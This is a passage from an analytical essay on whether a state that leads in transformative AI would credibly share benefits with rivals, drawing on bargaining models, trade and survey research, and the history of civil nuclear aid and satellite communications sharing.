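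Economists have studied a similar dilemma within countries. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can threaten revolution only in some years. In those years, the elite can hand out money or extend the vote. Handing out money costs the elite less, but the poor know the payments will stop when the danger passes. If they can threaten revolt only one year in ten, they can expect payments only about that often, so they will accept nothing less than the vote, which lets them set taxes in every later year.

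In its background to the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) concludes that an elite's promise of reform is often not credible. Consumption benefits are like handouts from such an elite, while shared know-how, or a say in how the leader uses its AI, is more like the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson also find that handouts can be enough if the threat comes back often. They suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state. A recipient that can cause trouble every year may therefore do well enough with medicines and money. If it can only cause trouble before the leader wins, it should ask for something more lasting.

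It is less obvious what would count as a lasting commitment between states. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite can't take the vote back after granting it, but a leader with overwhelming power could presumably ignore a foreign government's vote on its AI projects. Justen warns that the usual ways of making a commitment believable, such as treaties, inspections and agreed penalties, may stop working once a state has a decisive advantage.

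Stafford and Trager's model also doesn't explain why a leader would go on sharing after it has won, which is when it would have to honor a pledge like Aschenbrenner's. Their game effectively ends when somebody achieves transformative AI, after which neither side can make any further moves and the leader doesn't share its final discovery. The model therefore explains only how shared knowledge can keep a leader honest during the race. After a decisive win, the recipient's know-how wouldn't restrain the leader, so the dilemma is worst when the lead is large but not secure.

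### Benefits that the leader cannot take back

The laggard in the model does keep what it has already learned. In the example where a gap of two works, the leader needs ten discoveries on average to reach transformative AI and shares nine of them. Each shared discovery is permanently worth 0.45 per period to the laggard, so the nine together are worth about 4 per period, roughly what the laggard loses by coming second. Because the laggard receives this compensation before the leader wins, it doesn't need to trust the leader afterwards.

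This suggests another solution, which is to deliver benefits early and in a form the leader can't cancel. Justen points out that a state can hardly revoke money it has already paid but can cut off access to an AI model at any time. He concludes that revocable benefits need more credibility. Whether the leader can take a benefit back is separate from how much of it leaks.

| Benefit | What the recipient still has if the leader stops |
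|---|---|
| Regular shipments of a medicine | Whatever is in the warehouse |
| The formula, and a working factory | That medicine, for as long as it can run the factory |
| Yearly payments | The money already paid |
| A model as a service | The answers it has already received |
| Chips on its own soil | The chips, until they are out of date |
| Weights | A working copy, which also goes out of date |

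The second row, a formula and a factory for one drug, seems a better choice than what either side would think of first. The formula and factory are about as permanent as model weights and look much less useful for challenging anybody, though how much capability comes with a factory depends on the factory. A leader worried about a rival should therefore prefer sharing them to sharing chips, and a recipient worried about the leader should prefer them to shipments of the drug.

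Permanent benefits give the recipient only limited protection. Owning a factory that makes this year's cancer drug doesn't entitle the recipient to next year's, and if AI makes medicine advance quickly, most of the value lies in drugs that nobody has discovered yet. The more valuable future benefits are compared with today's, the less early delivery protects the recipient.

Early delivery, like a lump sum, also gives the recipient less reason to keep its side of the bargain once it has everything it was promised. It might help if both sides moved in small steps, with each delivery followed by a matching concession. Justen proposes something like this, in which China would first halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the US broke the agreement. But Stafford and Trager's argument applies here too. A halted programme loses value with every discovery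 the leader makes, so the right to restart it may not be worth much after a few years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the US and China could agree to share the benefits while neither knows who will win, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. This gives both a good reason to sign, but the essay also notes that the winner will have no incentive to share power once superintelligence exists. The losing side would therefore still need some hold over the winner when the benefits are due.

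### Leverage from somewhere else

A recipient might already have leverage that didn't come from the leader's gifts. In that case, the leader can send harmless goods and still have something to lose by stopping.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, offers a way to think about how much is enough. The model concerns humanity bargaining with AI, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is the people who control it. Suppose they care nothing for everyone else. They will then leave the weaker side at least as well off as before AI only if

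$$x < D + H$$

Here $x$ is the share of resources the weaker side needs to be that well off. $D$ is the fraction of its output the stronger side would lose without the weaker side's cooperation, and $H$ is the damage the weaker side could do, as a fraction of the stronger side's maximum output. If $x$ is 10%, $D$ is 8% and $H$ is 5%, the weaker side has enough leverage in principle, although the stronger side might still leave it with less by bargaining hard.

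Neither source of leverage is likely to last. If the stronger side's output grows tenfold and the possible damage stays the same, $H$ drops to 0.5%. $D$ also falls if AI and robots replace what the weaker side supplies. But growth should reduce $x$ too, since the weaker side can live well on a smaller share of a bigger economy. The result therefore depends on whether leverage or $x$ falls faster. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that leverage declines as AI improves.

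Supplying the leader with something useful isn't enough to give a country leverage. Mohseni shows that if the leader can buy the same input from several identical suppliers, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The only country that makes a crucial part for chip factories could bargain hard, but a country that mines a common metal would first need to form a cartel with other producers.

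Nuclear weapons may well protect a rival from conquest, but few governments would believe its threat of nuclear war over a late shipment of cancer drugs. To have leverage, a recipient needs a response that fits the size of the breach, such as closing a market or holding back a component.

The two sides could also create leverage on purpose. Patell and Guest discuss placing assets in escrow, where a third party holds them and the owner forfeits them if it breaks its word. In their most promising version, the US keeps many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and uses them remotely. They intend this to back a promise of military restraint, but it could also back a pledge to share benefits. If the host destroyed the chips after a breach, the leader would lose computing power and the recipient would gain none. Of the options discussed here, this comes closest to giving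 the recipient leverage without leakage. Seizing the chips would be worse for the leader, since a rival might end up with them just as relations had collapsed.

Patell and Guest see serious problems with escrow. A dominant state might take its assets back by force, and nobody knows how much it would need to put in escrow, particularly if AI creates fortunes far larger than today's. In a footnote, they suggest using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. They also think the US is very unlikely to agree to such arrangements today.

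### The motives that remain

If the owner of advanced AI sends only harmless goods, it need not fear arming a rival. But it could still stop sending them because of cost, indifference or a change of government, and a recipient without leverage can't do much about any of these.

The recipient's lack of leverage matters more when the benefit costs the owner more. It hardly matters for a drug that costs a few cents a dose, because a little goodwill or concern for its reputation might be enough to make the owner share it, but it matters a great deal for a permanent share of national income. Growth alone won't solve this because, as Mohseni argues about AI that doesn't care for people, an indifferent party has no reason to satisfy someone just because doing so takes little.

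Supplying harmless goods may even give the leader another motive for coercion. If a country depends on monthly shipments that it can't replace, the leader can threaten to suspend them whenever it wants a vote at the United Nations or a military base. The leader can find this tempting even if it doesn't fear the recipient or need money. Giving the recipient the formula and a factory to make the goods itself would reduce the temptation, as would a second supplier. Sharing the AI model's weights would also help, but a leader that still has a rival to worry about is unlikely to do that.

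## Do states hold back when a partner's gains could become power? Trade data and survey experiments

No state has yet had to decide whether to keep a promise like the one Aschenbrenner proposes, so nobody can directly observe how fear of arming a rival would affect that decision. But governments constantly decide whether to trade with countries that might become enemies, and trade usually makes both sides richer. If they avoid deals that would strengthen a rival, an AI leader might fail to keep its pledge for the same reason.

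### Trading with friends and enemies

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested this idea in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993). They argue that trade has a security externality, a side effect on countries' safety that buyers and sellers don't consider. Trade lets a country use its workers and factories more efficiently, and its government can spend some of the savings on the armed forces. Stronger allies make a country safer and stronger enemies endanger it, so they expected trade to be freer within military alliances than across them.

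They expected the effect to be larger in a bipolar system, which has two dominant powers, as in the Cold War. In a multipolar system, which has several, allies can change sides more easily, so a government that enriches an ally may be helping a future enemy.

Trade data from the 80 years beginning in 1905 supported both expectations. Alliances had a large and statistically significant effect on trade between pairs of countries, and the effect was stronger under bipolarity. In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek (2022) cite the study as a sign that states consider relative gains when they trade. If an AI leader with one serious rival behaved the same way, it would share readily with its allies and reluctantly with the rival.

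The figures may overstate the role of fear, though. Allies often have similar political systems and might trade more with each other even if no government worried about security. Cold War trade is especially hard to interpret because the Soviet bloc had planned economies, which would probably have bought little from the West anyway. Studies of alliances and trade have also reached inconsistent results, as Long (2003) points out in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*.

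Michael Mastanduno studied how officials made their decisions, which is closer to what we want to know about a leader. In research that Yeung and Quek cite, he found clear signs that Washington was seeking relative gains when it became more protectionist in the late 1980s. Washington was worried about Japan, a military ally, so officials may resent a partner's gains even when they don't expect to fight it.

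### What a country can do about a rival's gains

A country that fears a rival's growing wealth has other options besides refusing to trade. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, argues that it can spend part of its own gains on arms. Suppose trade is worth 10 to country A and 30 to its rival B, and B spends a tenth of its gain on its military. If A can cancel the threat by spending the same amount, it pays 3 and keeps 7. More generally, if the two countries gain $g_A$ and $g_B$, and B spends a fraction $m$ of its gain on arms, A is better off trading as long as

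$$m \cdot g_B < g_A$$

With $m$ at 10%, A would do better to refuse only if B gained more than ten times as much as A. Morrow concludes that concern over relative gains shouldn't block trade, even between rivals.

An AI leader that gives medicines away has no gains from trade to spend on arms, but it may benefit from its pledge in other ways. In the earlier example, the leader gained 3 overall by keeping its pledge, and it could spend that on defence. If each unit of spending cancels one unit of leaked capability, defending against a transfer worth 5 to the recipient costs 5λ, so the leader can tolerate leakage of up to 0.6. A leader with a clear lead that accepted the danger instead of arming could tolerate 0.3 over one year and only 0.03 over ten. Arming therefore helps most when leaked capability stays dangerous for a long time, provided that the defences last as long.

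The leader may have to spend more than this to stay safe. If defending against a leaked pathogen design costs twenty times what the design is worth to the recipient, the limit falls back to 0.03. The recipient may also respond to the leader's new weapons by buying more of its own, as states do in Fearon's model of arming.

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, predicted that security fears would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because Liberman expected a multipolar world, in which alliances shift too much for a state to make itself safer by cutting trade. Another reason was that the countries most threatening to each other were unlikely to gain very unequally from trade. Cutting trade could also make a potential enemy more hostile. The same risk applies to a sharing pledge, since a leader that stops its deliveries out of fear may give the recipient a reason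 to become an enemy.

The prediction fit events well for about two decades. The United States was far ahead of China in the 1990s and pursued a policy of engagement while China grew much faster. In April 2018, when the gap was much smaller, the United States began a trade war with China. The next president, from the other party, had kept the tariffs as of 2022, according to *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022). The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

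American trade with China may be the closest precedent in trade for an AI leader, because the United States had no equal in the 1990s. It let a possible rival grow rich while its lead looked secure, and became less willing as the lead shrank. Besides fear, economic harm at home could explain the change. Nguyen and colleagues also describe research by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who found that American communities competing with Chinese imports lost jobs and wages. Voters there could want tariffs without caring about the balance of power. The chip restrictions are harder to explain this way, since they cost American companies sales.

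### When people mind a partner's gains

Survey experiments can separate some of these motives because researchers can change one detail of a deal and keep the rest the same. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, asked students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. The other country was Russia, China, Japan or Canada, chosen at random. Respondents were more likely to support the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

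People seem to have thought at least partly about economic competition, because if they cared only about military danger, Russia's nuclear weapons should have worried them more than Japan's economy. Rousseau also found that people often follow other rules, such as fairness, or compare gains but not losses.

Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) varied the partner's wealth, whether it was an ally or an enemy, and how the gains were divided. Yeung and Quek report that Americans most favored trade restrictions when the United States was losing ground to a rich enemy. This fits Powell's argument that alarm depends on what a partner could do with its gains, since a rich enemy has the means and a motive to do harm.

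Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, found no such alarm on average. They showed 2,350 Americans a trade policy that would affect jobs in the United States and in partner countries. In one version both sides gained jobs, and in another the United States gained jobs while its partners lost them. Average support was almost identical, at 2.78 on a four-point scale for one version and 2.74 for the other. Political Science Now's *In new APSR article political scientists ask how much is one American worth* describes a later study by Mutz and Lee that found the same result for Americans, but Canadians preferred the version in which both sides gained.

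The averages combine two groups with opposite preferences. Mutz and Kim had earlier measured how far people value hierarchy over equality between groups, a trait psychologists call social dominance orientation. People below the median preferred both countries to gain, while people above it preferred the partner to lose. So did the roughly half of the sample who believed that trade helps one country only by hurting another. These people may want to come out ahead largely regardless of what the partner could do with its gains, so giving the partner only harmless benefits might not reassure them.

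Yeung and Quek suspect another reason for the flat average. A policy that makes the partner lose jobs gives Americans a relative gain, but some people dislike doing harm, and the two reactions could cancel out. To separate them, Yeung and Quek surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in August 2018, soon after the trade war began. Some people read a proposal to remove import limits, which would benefit both sides. Others read a proposal to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt foreigners. About half of each group also read that the proposal would affect foreigners more than Americans. Everyone rated the proposal they read from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

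| Proposal | Trading partner | Support without the extra detail | Support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits; the partner gains more than the US | China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits; the partner gains more than the US | Unnamed country | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits; the partner loses more than the US gains | China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits; the partner loses more than the US gains | Unnamed country | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

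Americans minded when China gained more than they did. They minded much less when the country was unnamed, and the drop in score there could be due to chance. But even the deal that favoured China scored above the midpoint of 3, so the average respondent still leaned towards accepting it. People also didn't want China to suffer. Many explained their answers by saying they didn't want to hurt anyone, and more did so when the foreign losses were larger.

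None of this shows that people were thinking about a partner's military power. Carnegie and Gaikwad (2022) come closest in *Public Opinion on Geopolitics and Trade*. In several survey experiments in the United States and India, respondents preferred trading with allies over adversaries by large margins. Carnegie and Gaikwad attribute this to existing dislike of adversaries, made stronger by worry that trade would build up the partner's military. Security externalities therefore matter to ordinary people too.

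### When a country expects to fall behind

The American public also seems to care how its country's income will change relative to a trading partner's, as the model of fading and growing leads would suggest. Nguyen and colleagues surveyed 1,900 people in the United States and 2,494 in China between November 2020 and February 2021. They showed most respondents a graph of national income up to 2030, with their own country either pulling ahead of a trading partner or falling behind it. They then asked respondents to rate a trade agreement with that partner from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

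Americans who saw no graph rated the agreement 0.7 on average. The average was 0.4 among those who read that an unnamed country would overtake the United States, and 0.1 among those who read that China would. Nguyen and colleagues describe these as drops of 43% and 86%, but the percentages depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would average 3.7, 3.4 and 3.1, and the larger drop would be only 16%. The shift is still substantial for one graph and a short text.

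In China, support for trade fell from 0.8 to 0.7 when people read that their country was declining. It fell further when they read that China was overtaking the United States, although the theory predicted that a rising country would welcome trade. Simply mentioning the United States seems to have lowered support. The American reaction to China therefore probably reflects some distrust of China as well as fear of decline. *Great Power Dynamics and International Economic Cooperation* (2024), the published version of the study, still concludes that people in a rising power support trade with the other country more than people in a declining power do.

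The respondents most like citizens of an AI leader are the Americans who saw a graph of their country widening its lead in national income. They supported the agreement about as much as people who saw no graph, so the growing lead made them neither less willing to trade nor more generous. That version of the survey didn't name the partner country, so it isn't clear how they would have felt about a China that was falling behind. A lead in national income is also very different from the military superiority that Aschenbrenner imagines.

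### From a trade deal to a one-sided pledge

Unlike a trade agreement, which offers something to both sides, a sharing pledge may offer the leader's own citizens very little. The closest comparison is a third version of Mutz and Kim's policy, in which Americans lost jobs and foreigners gained them. Only 22% of respondents favoured it, even when 1,000 foreigners gained a job for one American who lost one. Support was 69% higher on average when the United States benefited, whatever happened to the partner. If people feel similarly about a pledge, losses at home could turn them against it well before they worry about leakage. Job losses are an especially unpopular kind of loss, though, and a leader made rich by AI might be able to share without anyone losing work.

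Public opinion could help keep deliveries going once they have begun. Yeung and Quek argue that turning down a deal that would benefit both sides doesn't actively harm foreigners, because it leaves them where they were. Cutting off medicines that patients already depend on would harm them, much as import limits do, and Americans liked import limits less when the damage abroad was greater. It might therefore be harder for a leader to stop sending malaria drugs after five years than never to start. The public might not feel the same sympathy if the leader stopped supporting data centres abroad.

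People in the recipient country would react as well. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) describes three survey experiments in China, where learning about American protectionism reduced support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation had the same result. Respondents partly wanted to retaliate against the United States and partly became less enthusiastic about trade in general. This gives the leader another reason to keep its word, as long as it still needs the recipient's cooperation.

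Governments don't always do what their citizens want. Nguyen and colleagues argue that public opinion limits a country's economic strategy over the long run, even in China, but accept that short-term decisions may not follow it. Officials might also be more fearful than the public because they read intelligence reports, or less fearful because they know how far ahead their country is. A company that controls the most advanced AI might respond to voters even less than a government does.

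The surveys are least helpful on whether the kind of benefit matters. Mutz and Kim, Yeung and Quek, and Nguyen and colleagues varied who would gain or how the balance of power would change, but they didn't compare different kinds of benefit, such as a drug and a chip. The best clue comes from Carnegie and Gaikwad. If people avoid trading with adversaries partly because they fear strengthening the adversaries' armies, a gift with no military use should remove that part of their reluctance, but not the part that comes from disliking the adversary.

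## Sharing the product but not the process: civil nuclear aid and communications satellites

Nuclear power and satellite communications offer better evidence than survey answers do about what happens to a technology once another country has it. The United States had a large lead in both when it began to share them. In each case it tried to share the product, such as electricity or telephone circuits, while keeping to itself the process that could also make bombs or missiles.

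### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed sharing civil nuclear technology in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. As Hymans (2011) recounts, this "Atoms for Peace" idea later became part of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to build any but keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager, whose race model formalizes this bargain, think civil nuclear aid helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons.

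Civil nuclear aid carried an obvious risk from the start, because reactor fuel can be turned into material for a bomb. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share to about 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside any reactor that runs on uranium, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically from the spent fuel. A country with a reactor but no enrichment or reprocessing plant has some of the ingredients of a bomb but can't yet make one.

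Some civil nuclear aid is much less useful for making a weapon than other kinds. Hospitals use molybdenum-99 for scans, and nobody could build a nuclear weapon from it. It loses half its radioactivity every 66 hours, so a hospital that imports it depends on constant deliveries. A research reactor would let a country make its own isotopes, but it would also give its engineers training and produce plutonium.

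### How India made a bomb from a gift

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later named CIRUS, as foreign aid. The United States supplied the heavy water that let the reactor run on natural uranium. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes only, but nobody arranged inspections. The IAEA was not founded until 1957.

CIRUS produced 40 megawatts of heat. A reactor of this kind makes roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day of operation, so if CIRUS ran 60% of the time, it would have made about 40 × 365 × 0.6 = 8,760 grams a year, somewhat more than a simple bomb needs. To extract the plutonium, India built its own reprocessing plant in the early 1960s, helped by declassified American methods and scientists trained in American laboratories. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

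That description was awkward to refute because the agreement with Canada had never defined "peaceful". (Aschenbrenner doesn't define "peaceful benefits" either.) India also gave up very little to get its plutonium, because CIRUS could make medical isotopes and bomb material at the same time. Aid money is different, since a government that spends it on missiles can't also spend it on hospitals.

The reactor Canada gave India was not enough by itself, since India had to build the reprocessing plant. India would probably have eventually built a suitable reactor without Canada, so perhaps the fairest measure of how much capability leaked is the number of years India saved.

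Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976, while it was still helping India build two power reactors in Rajasthan. The United States had promised in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. In 1978 Congress restricted nuclear exports to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do. American deliveries stopped in the early 1980s, before the thirty years were up, and France took over.

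India lost its fuel supply for Tarapur because of what it had done with a different gift, even though the Tarapur fuel had not gone into the bomb and inspectors were watching the plant. The inequality used earlier counts only each gift's own leakage, and this case suggests that it overestimates the leader's reliability. A leader that promises medicines and chips together may stop both if the chips turn up in a military laboratory, so the recipient's supply of medicines is safer under a separate agreement.

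### Why the statistical studies disagree

India might be an exception, but several political scientists have looked for a general pattern. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examines more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received peaceful aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for aid that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

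In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) looked only at "sensitive" nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000. Kroenig defines this as help designing or building nuclear weapons, the supply of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make it. Ordinary reactors and fuel services don't count. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, and a fourth, North Korea, followed in 2006. Six of the 140 or so other countries in the data had it by 2000.

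After adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries and other differences, Kroenig estimates that sensitive assistance raised the yearly risk of acquiring the bomb by 711%, to about eight times the level without it. Such estimates rest on the very few countries that have acquired the bomb. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3 times to 28 times, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

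*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) makes the contrary case. It examines whether countries with power reactors, which generate electricity, were more likely to seek or get the bomb. Between 1954 and 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25% for a country without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the chance was 0.51% for countries with an energy programme and 0.20% for those without.

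The two comparisons point in opposite directions because they rest on so few cases. The 0.17% is a single case, Argentina, in 592 country-years, and the 0.51% is four cases in 780. Once Miller adjusts for wealth and industry, an energy programme raises the estimated odds of seeking the bomb by 40%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. An industrial base multiplies the odds by more than seven. Miller concedes that the tests have limited power, and with four cases they could easily miss a real doubling of the risk.

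| Study | What it counts as sharing | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann, 1950–2000 | Civil cooperation agreements of every kind | Starting a weapons programme; getting the bomb | Both more likely |
| Kroenig, 1945–2000 | Bomb designs, bomb material, help with enrichment or reprocessing | Getting the bomb | Yearly risk about 8 times as high |
| Miller, 1954–2000 | Power reactors, running or under construction | Starting a weapons programme | Odds 1.4 times as high, not significant |
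| Miller, since 1954 | The same | Getting the bomb, among countries that tried | 4 of 9 with an energy programme, 3 of 8 without |

The last row also depends on how countries are classified. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, because a foreign consortium briefly worked on a reactor there, the success rates become 50% with a programme and about 29% without. Even that gap shrinks or reverses under other scholars' lists of which countries sought the bomb.

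These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the studies measure different kinds of help. Help with enrichment and reprocessing is strongly linked to weapons, while power stations are linked weakly if at all. Brown and Kaplow's 2014 study of the IAEA's technical aid fits this pattern. According to Miller, it links aid on the fuel cycle (the making and handling of nuclear fuel) to a higher likelihood of proliferation. The agreements in Fuhrmann's data cover many kinds of help. More than twenty countries in that data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, so they may have received mostly training and research equipment.

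Only Fuhrmann's broad measure captures CIRUS, the source of the best-known leak in the history of nuclear aid. Kroenig's list omits India because it built its own reprocessing plant, and Miller leaves out research reactors. This is a reason to take Fuhrmann's measure seriously, even if one doubts its precision.

### Who asks for help, and who gives it

Nuclear aid and bombs could be correlated even if the aid made no difference, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek aid. Some governments clearly wanted a bomb first. In France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, the weapons programme came before work on the first power reactor. Sweden set up its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapon.

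Kroenig addresses this problem by pairing countries that received sensitive assistance with very similar countries that did not, which raises the estimated increase in risk to more than 1,200%. But the pairs are matched on things scholars can measure, such as income and rivalries, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a government wants the bomb. Comparing only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes is a better check. Among them, the increase falls to 338%, which brings the risk to a little over four times that of programmes without such help. Some of the larger figure therefore probably reflects how much governments wanted the bomb, though a good deal of the effect seems to come from the help itself.

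Suppliers had their own reasons for sharing nuclear technology. According to Kroenig, the Soviet Union helped China from 1958 partly because it feared an American attack on the mainland and wanted China to be better able to deter one. France built Israel a plutonium reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* attributes such choices to strategy rather than a need for cash. It argues that states export sensitive technology when doing so will constrain an enemy, and hold back when it would threaten themselves. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) suggests that strategy also guides less sensitive aid.

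Some suppliers were content to see the recipient armed, so a good part of the leakage Kroenig measures was not accidental. An AI leader worried about a rival would choose more carefully what it shared and with whom, and an eightfold risk is a poor forecast of the results. But the mechanism Kroenig stresses does carry over. It is the transfer of tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers acquire by trial and error. A uranium centrifuge spins at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced teams often crash theirs. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant worked. Iraq had no such help, and failed with several methods over a decade before settling on one.

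### How dependence held some states back

Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that the link between the two is weak because the programme also makes a bomb politically harder to build. The programme attracts spies and inspectors, and it depends on supplies that can be cut off.

By the early 1960s Sweden had heavy water from the United States, but using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of the supply agreement. Sweden also had no reprocessing plant and could not justify building one on civil grounds before 1975. Its officials then concluded that light-water reactors, the most common type today, would be cheaper. Hibbs (2021) notes that these reactors must be shut down to refuel, and that their plutonium is less attractive for weapons. They would also have run on enriched fuel from the United States, which deliberately kept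 the price low and required American inspections.

Taiwan and South Korea started nuclear weapons programmes and, shortly afterwards, nuclear energy programmes. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials argued for accepting American demands. Nuclear plants would soon make half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced threats from both Canada and the United States. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also feared losing American military protection, which may have mattered more than the fuel.

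A country that depends on monthly shipments has reason to fear this kind of pressure. It helped the supplier limit leakage, but it works only if the supplier is willing to use it. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all got the bomb while they had nuclear energy programmes under way. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when it put other goals first. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid whatever they did about the bomb.

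A visible civil nuclear programme makes the giver less likely to underestimate a recipient's progress towards a bomb, but more likely to overestimate it. Miller used sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking the bomb. The agencies underestimated progress in 52% of assessments when the country had no energy programme and in only 15% when it had one. Overall accuracy hardly improved, though, because overestimates rose from 15% without an energy programme to 48% with one. These false alarms can hurt a recipient that is keeping its side of a bargain, since a leader can stop its deliveries over a weapon that doesn't exist.

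Hymans goes further than Miller and argues that civil cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build a bomb. That is hard to reconcile with CIRUS, but Hymans is right that more technical help doesn't always add to that capacity.

Withholding civil nuclear technology would not have stopped a determined state either. Israel, North Korea and Syria all worked on weapons without an energy programme. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq could reach a nuclear weapons capability by the 1990s only if someone sold it a sizeable reactor, preferably for power. Iraq instead secretly pursued uranium enrichment, and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. A gift adds less danger than its contents suggest if the recipient can get the same capability another way.

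### Fuel in place of know-how

The neatest attempt to separate product from process concerns uranium enrichment. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, but a plant that can enrich uranium for reactors can also make bomb material. A country that buys its fuel can generate nuclear power without an enrichment plant. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes and only twelve produced fuel rods for light-water reactors, so most already bought their fuel.

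Even supplying reactor fuel without enrichment technology gives the recipient some of the enrichment needed for a weapon. Enriching natural uranium to 5% takes roughly three-quarters of the work of enriching it to 90%. The fuel is useless for a weapon if the recipient can't enrich it further, but a recipient with a hidden enrichment plant would start with most of the work done.

Buyers worry that the seller will stop supplying fuel. To reassure them, the IAEA set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gave $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, and governments provided most of the rest. A country whose supply fails for political reasons can buy from the bank at the market price if it accepts full IAEA inspections and is in good standing with the inspectors.

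The bank holds about 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor. A reactor that size replaces about a third of its fuel at a time, so the stock would keep it running for perhaps three to five years. That may well be long enough to settle a dispute with a supplier, but the stock could hardly support several countries at once. The sceptical essay *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* says it is unclear why anybody still regards the bank as a practical way to restrain nuclear weapons.

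Some states have preferred not to rely on fuel from others. Iran invested in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment plant, in the 1970s, but fell out with France over the contract after its 1979 revolution and never received any of the uranium. It has cited this as a reason to enrich its own. India lost its American fuel supply for the Tarapur reactors. When the IAEA's board voted on a nuclear fuel bank in 2010, no country voted against it, but six abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Many developing countries suspected that an offer of guaranteed fuel would turn into pressure to give up enrichment, which they regard as a right under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

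A supplier can't easily tell such distrust from a wish to keep the option of building a bomb. Miller cites a count of 21 countries that have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and some research suggests that having these facilities is enough to bring bargaining power and deterrence. A state might refuse foreign fuel because suppliers have let it down before, because it wants that bargaining power, or both, and it would give the same public explanation in each case.

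The United States has also asked countries to promise explicitly not to make nuclear fuel. The United Arab Emirates agreed to this in 2009, and Taiwan did later, on terms known in the field as the "Gold Standard". Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes how quickly the State Department distanced itself from the phrase after the news about Taiwan. Miller argues against demanding such terms, because buyers can go to Russia, which doesn't ask for them. American companies had sold four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in early 2017. A supplier can insist on sharing only the product until a competitor is willing to sell the process as well.

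### Telephone calls for everyone, rockets for a few

The United States shared satellite communications in a similar way. Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962, and two years later the United States and its partners founded Intelsat, an international body through which they would own the satellites jointly. Comsat managed the system and began with 61% of the shares. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls across the Atlantic. By 1973 Intelsat had about eighty member countries, many of them poor.

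An Intelsat member needed a ground station to use the service, but learned nothing about building rockets from owning one. The service was therefore close to a pure consumption benefit. But a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can be modified to carry a warhead. In 1964 the White House ordered officials not to help France develop its nuclear missiles. In 1965, in National Security Action Memorandum 338, it ordered them not to assist foreign communications satellites in ways that would encourage systems separate from Intelsat.

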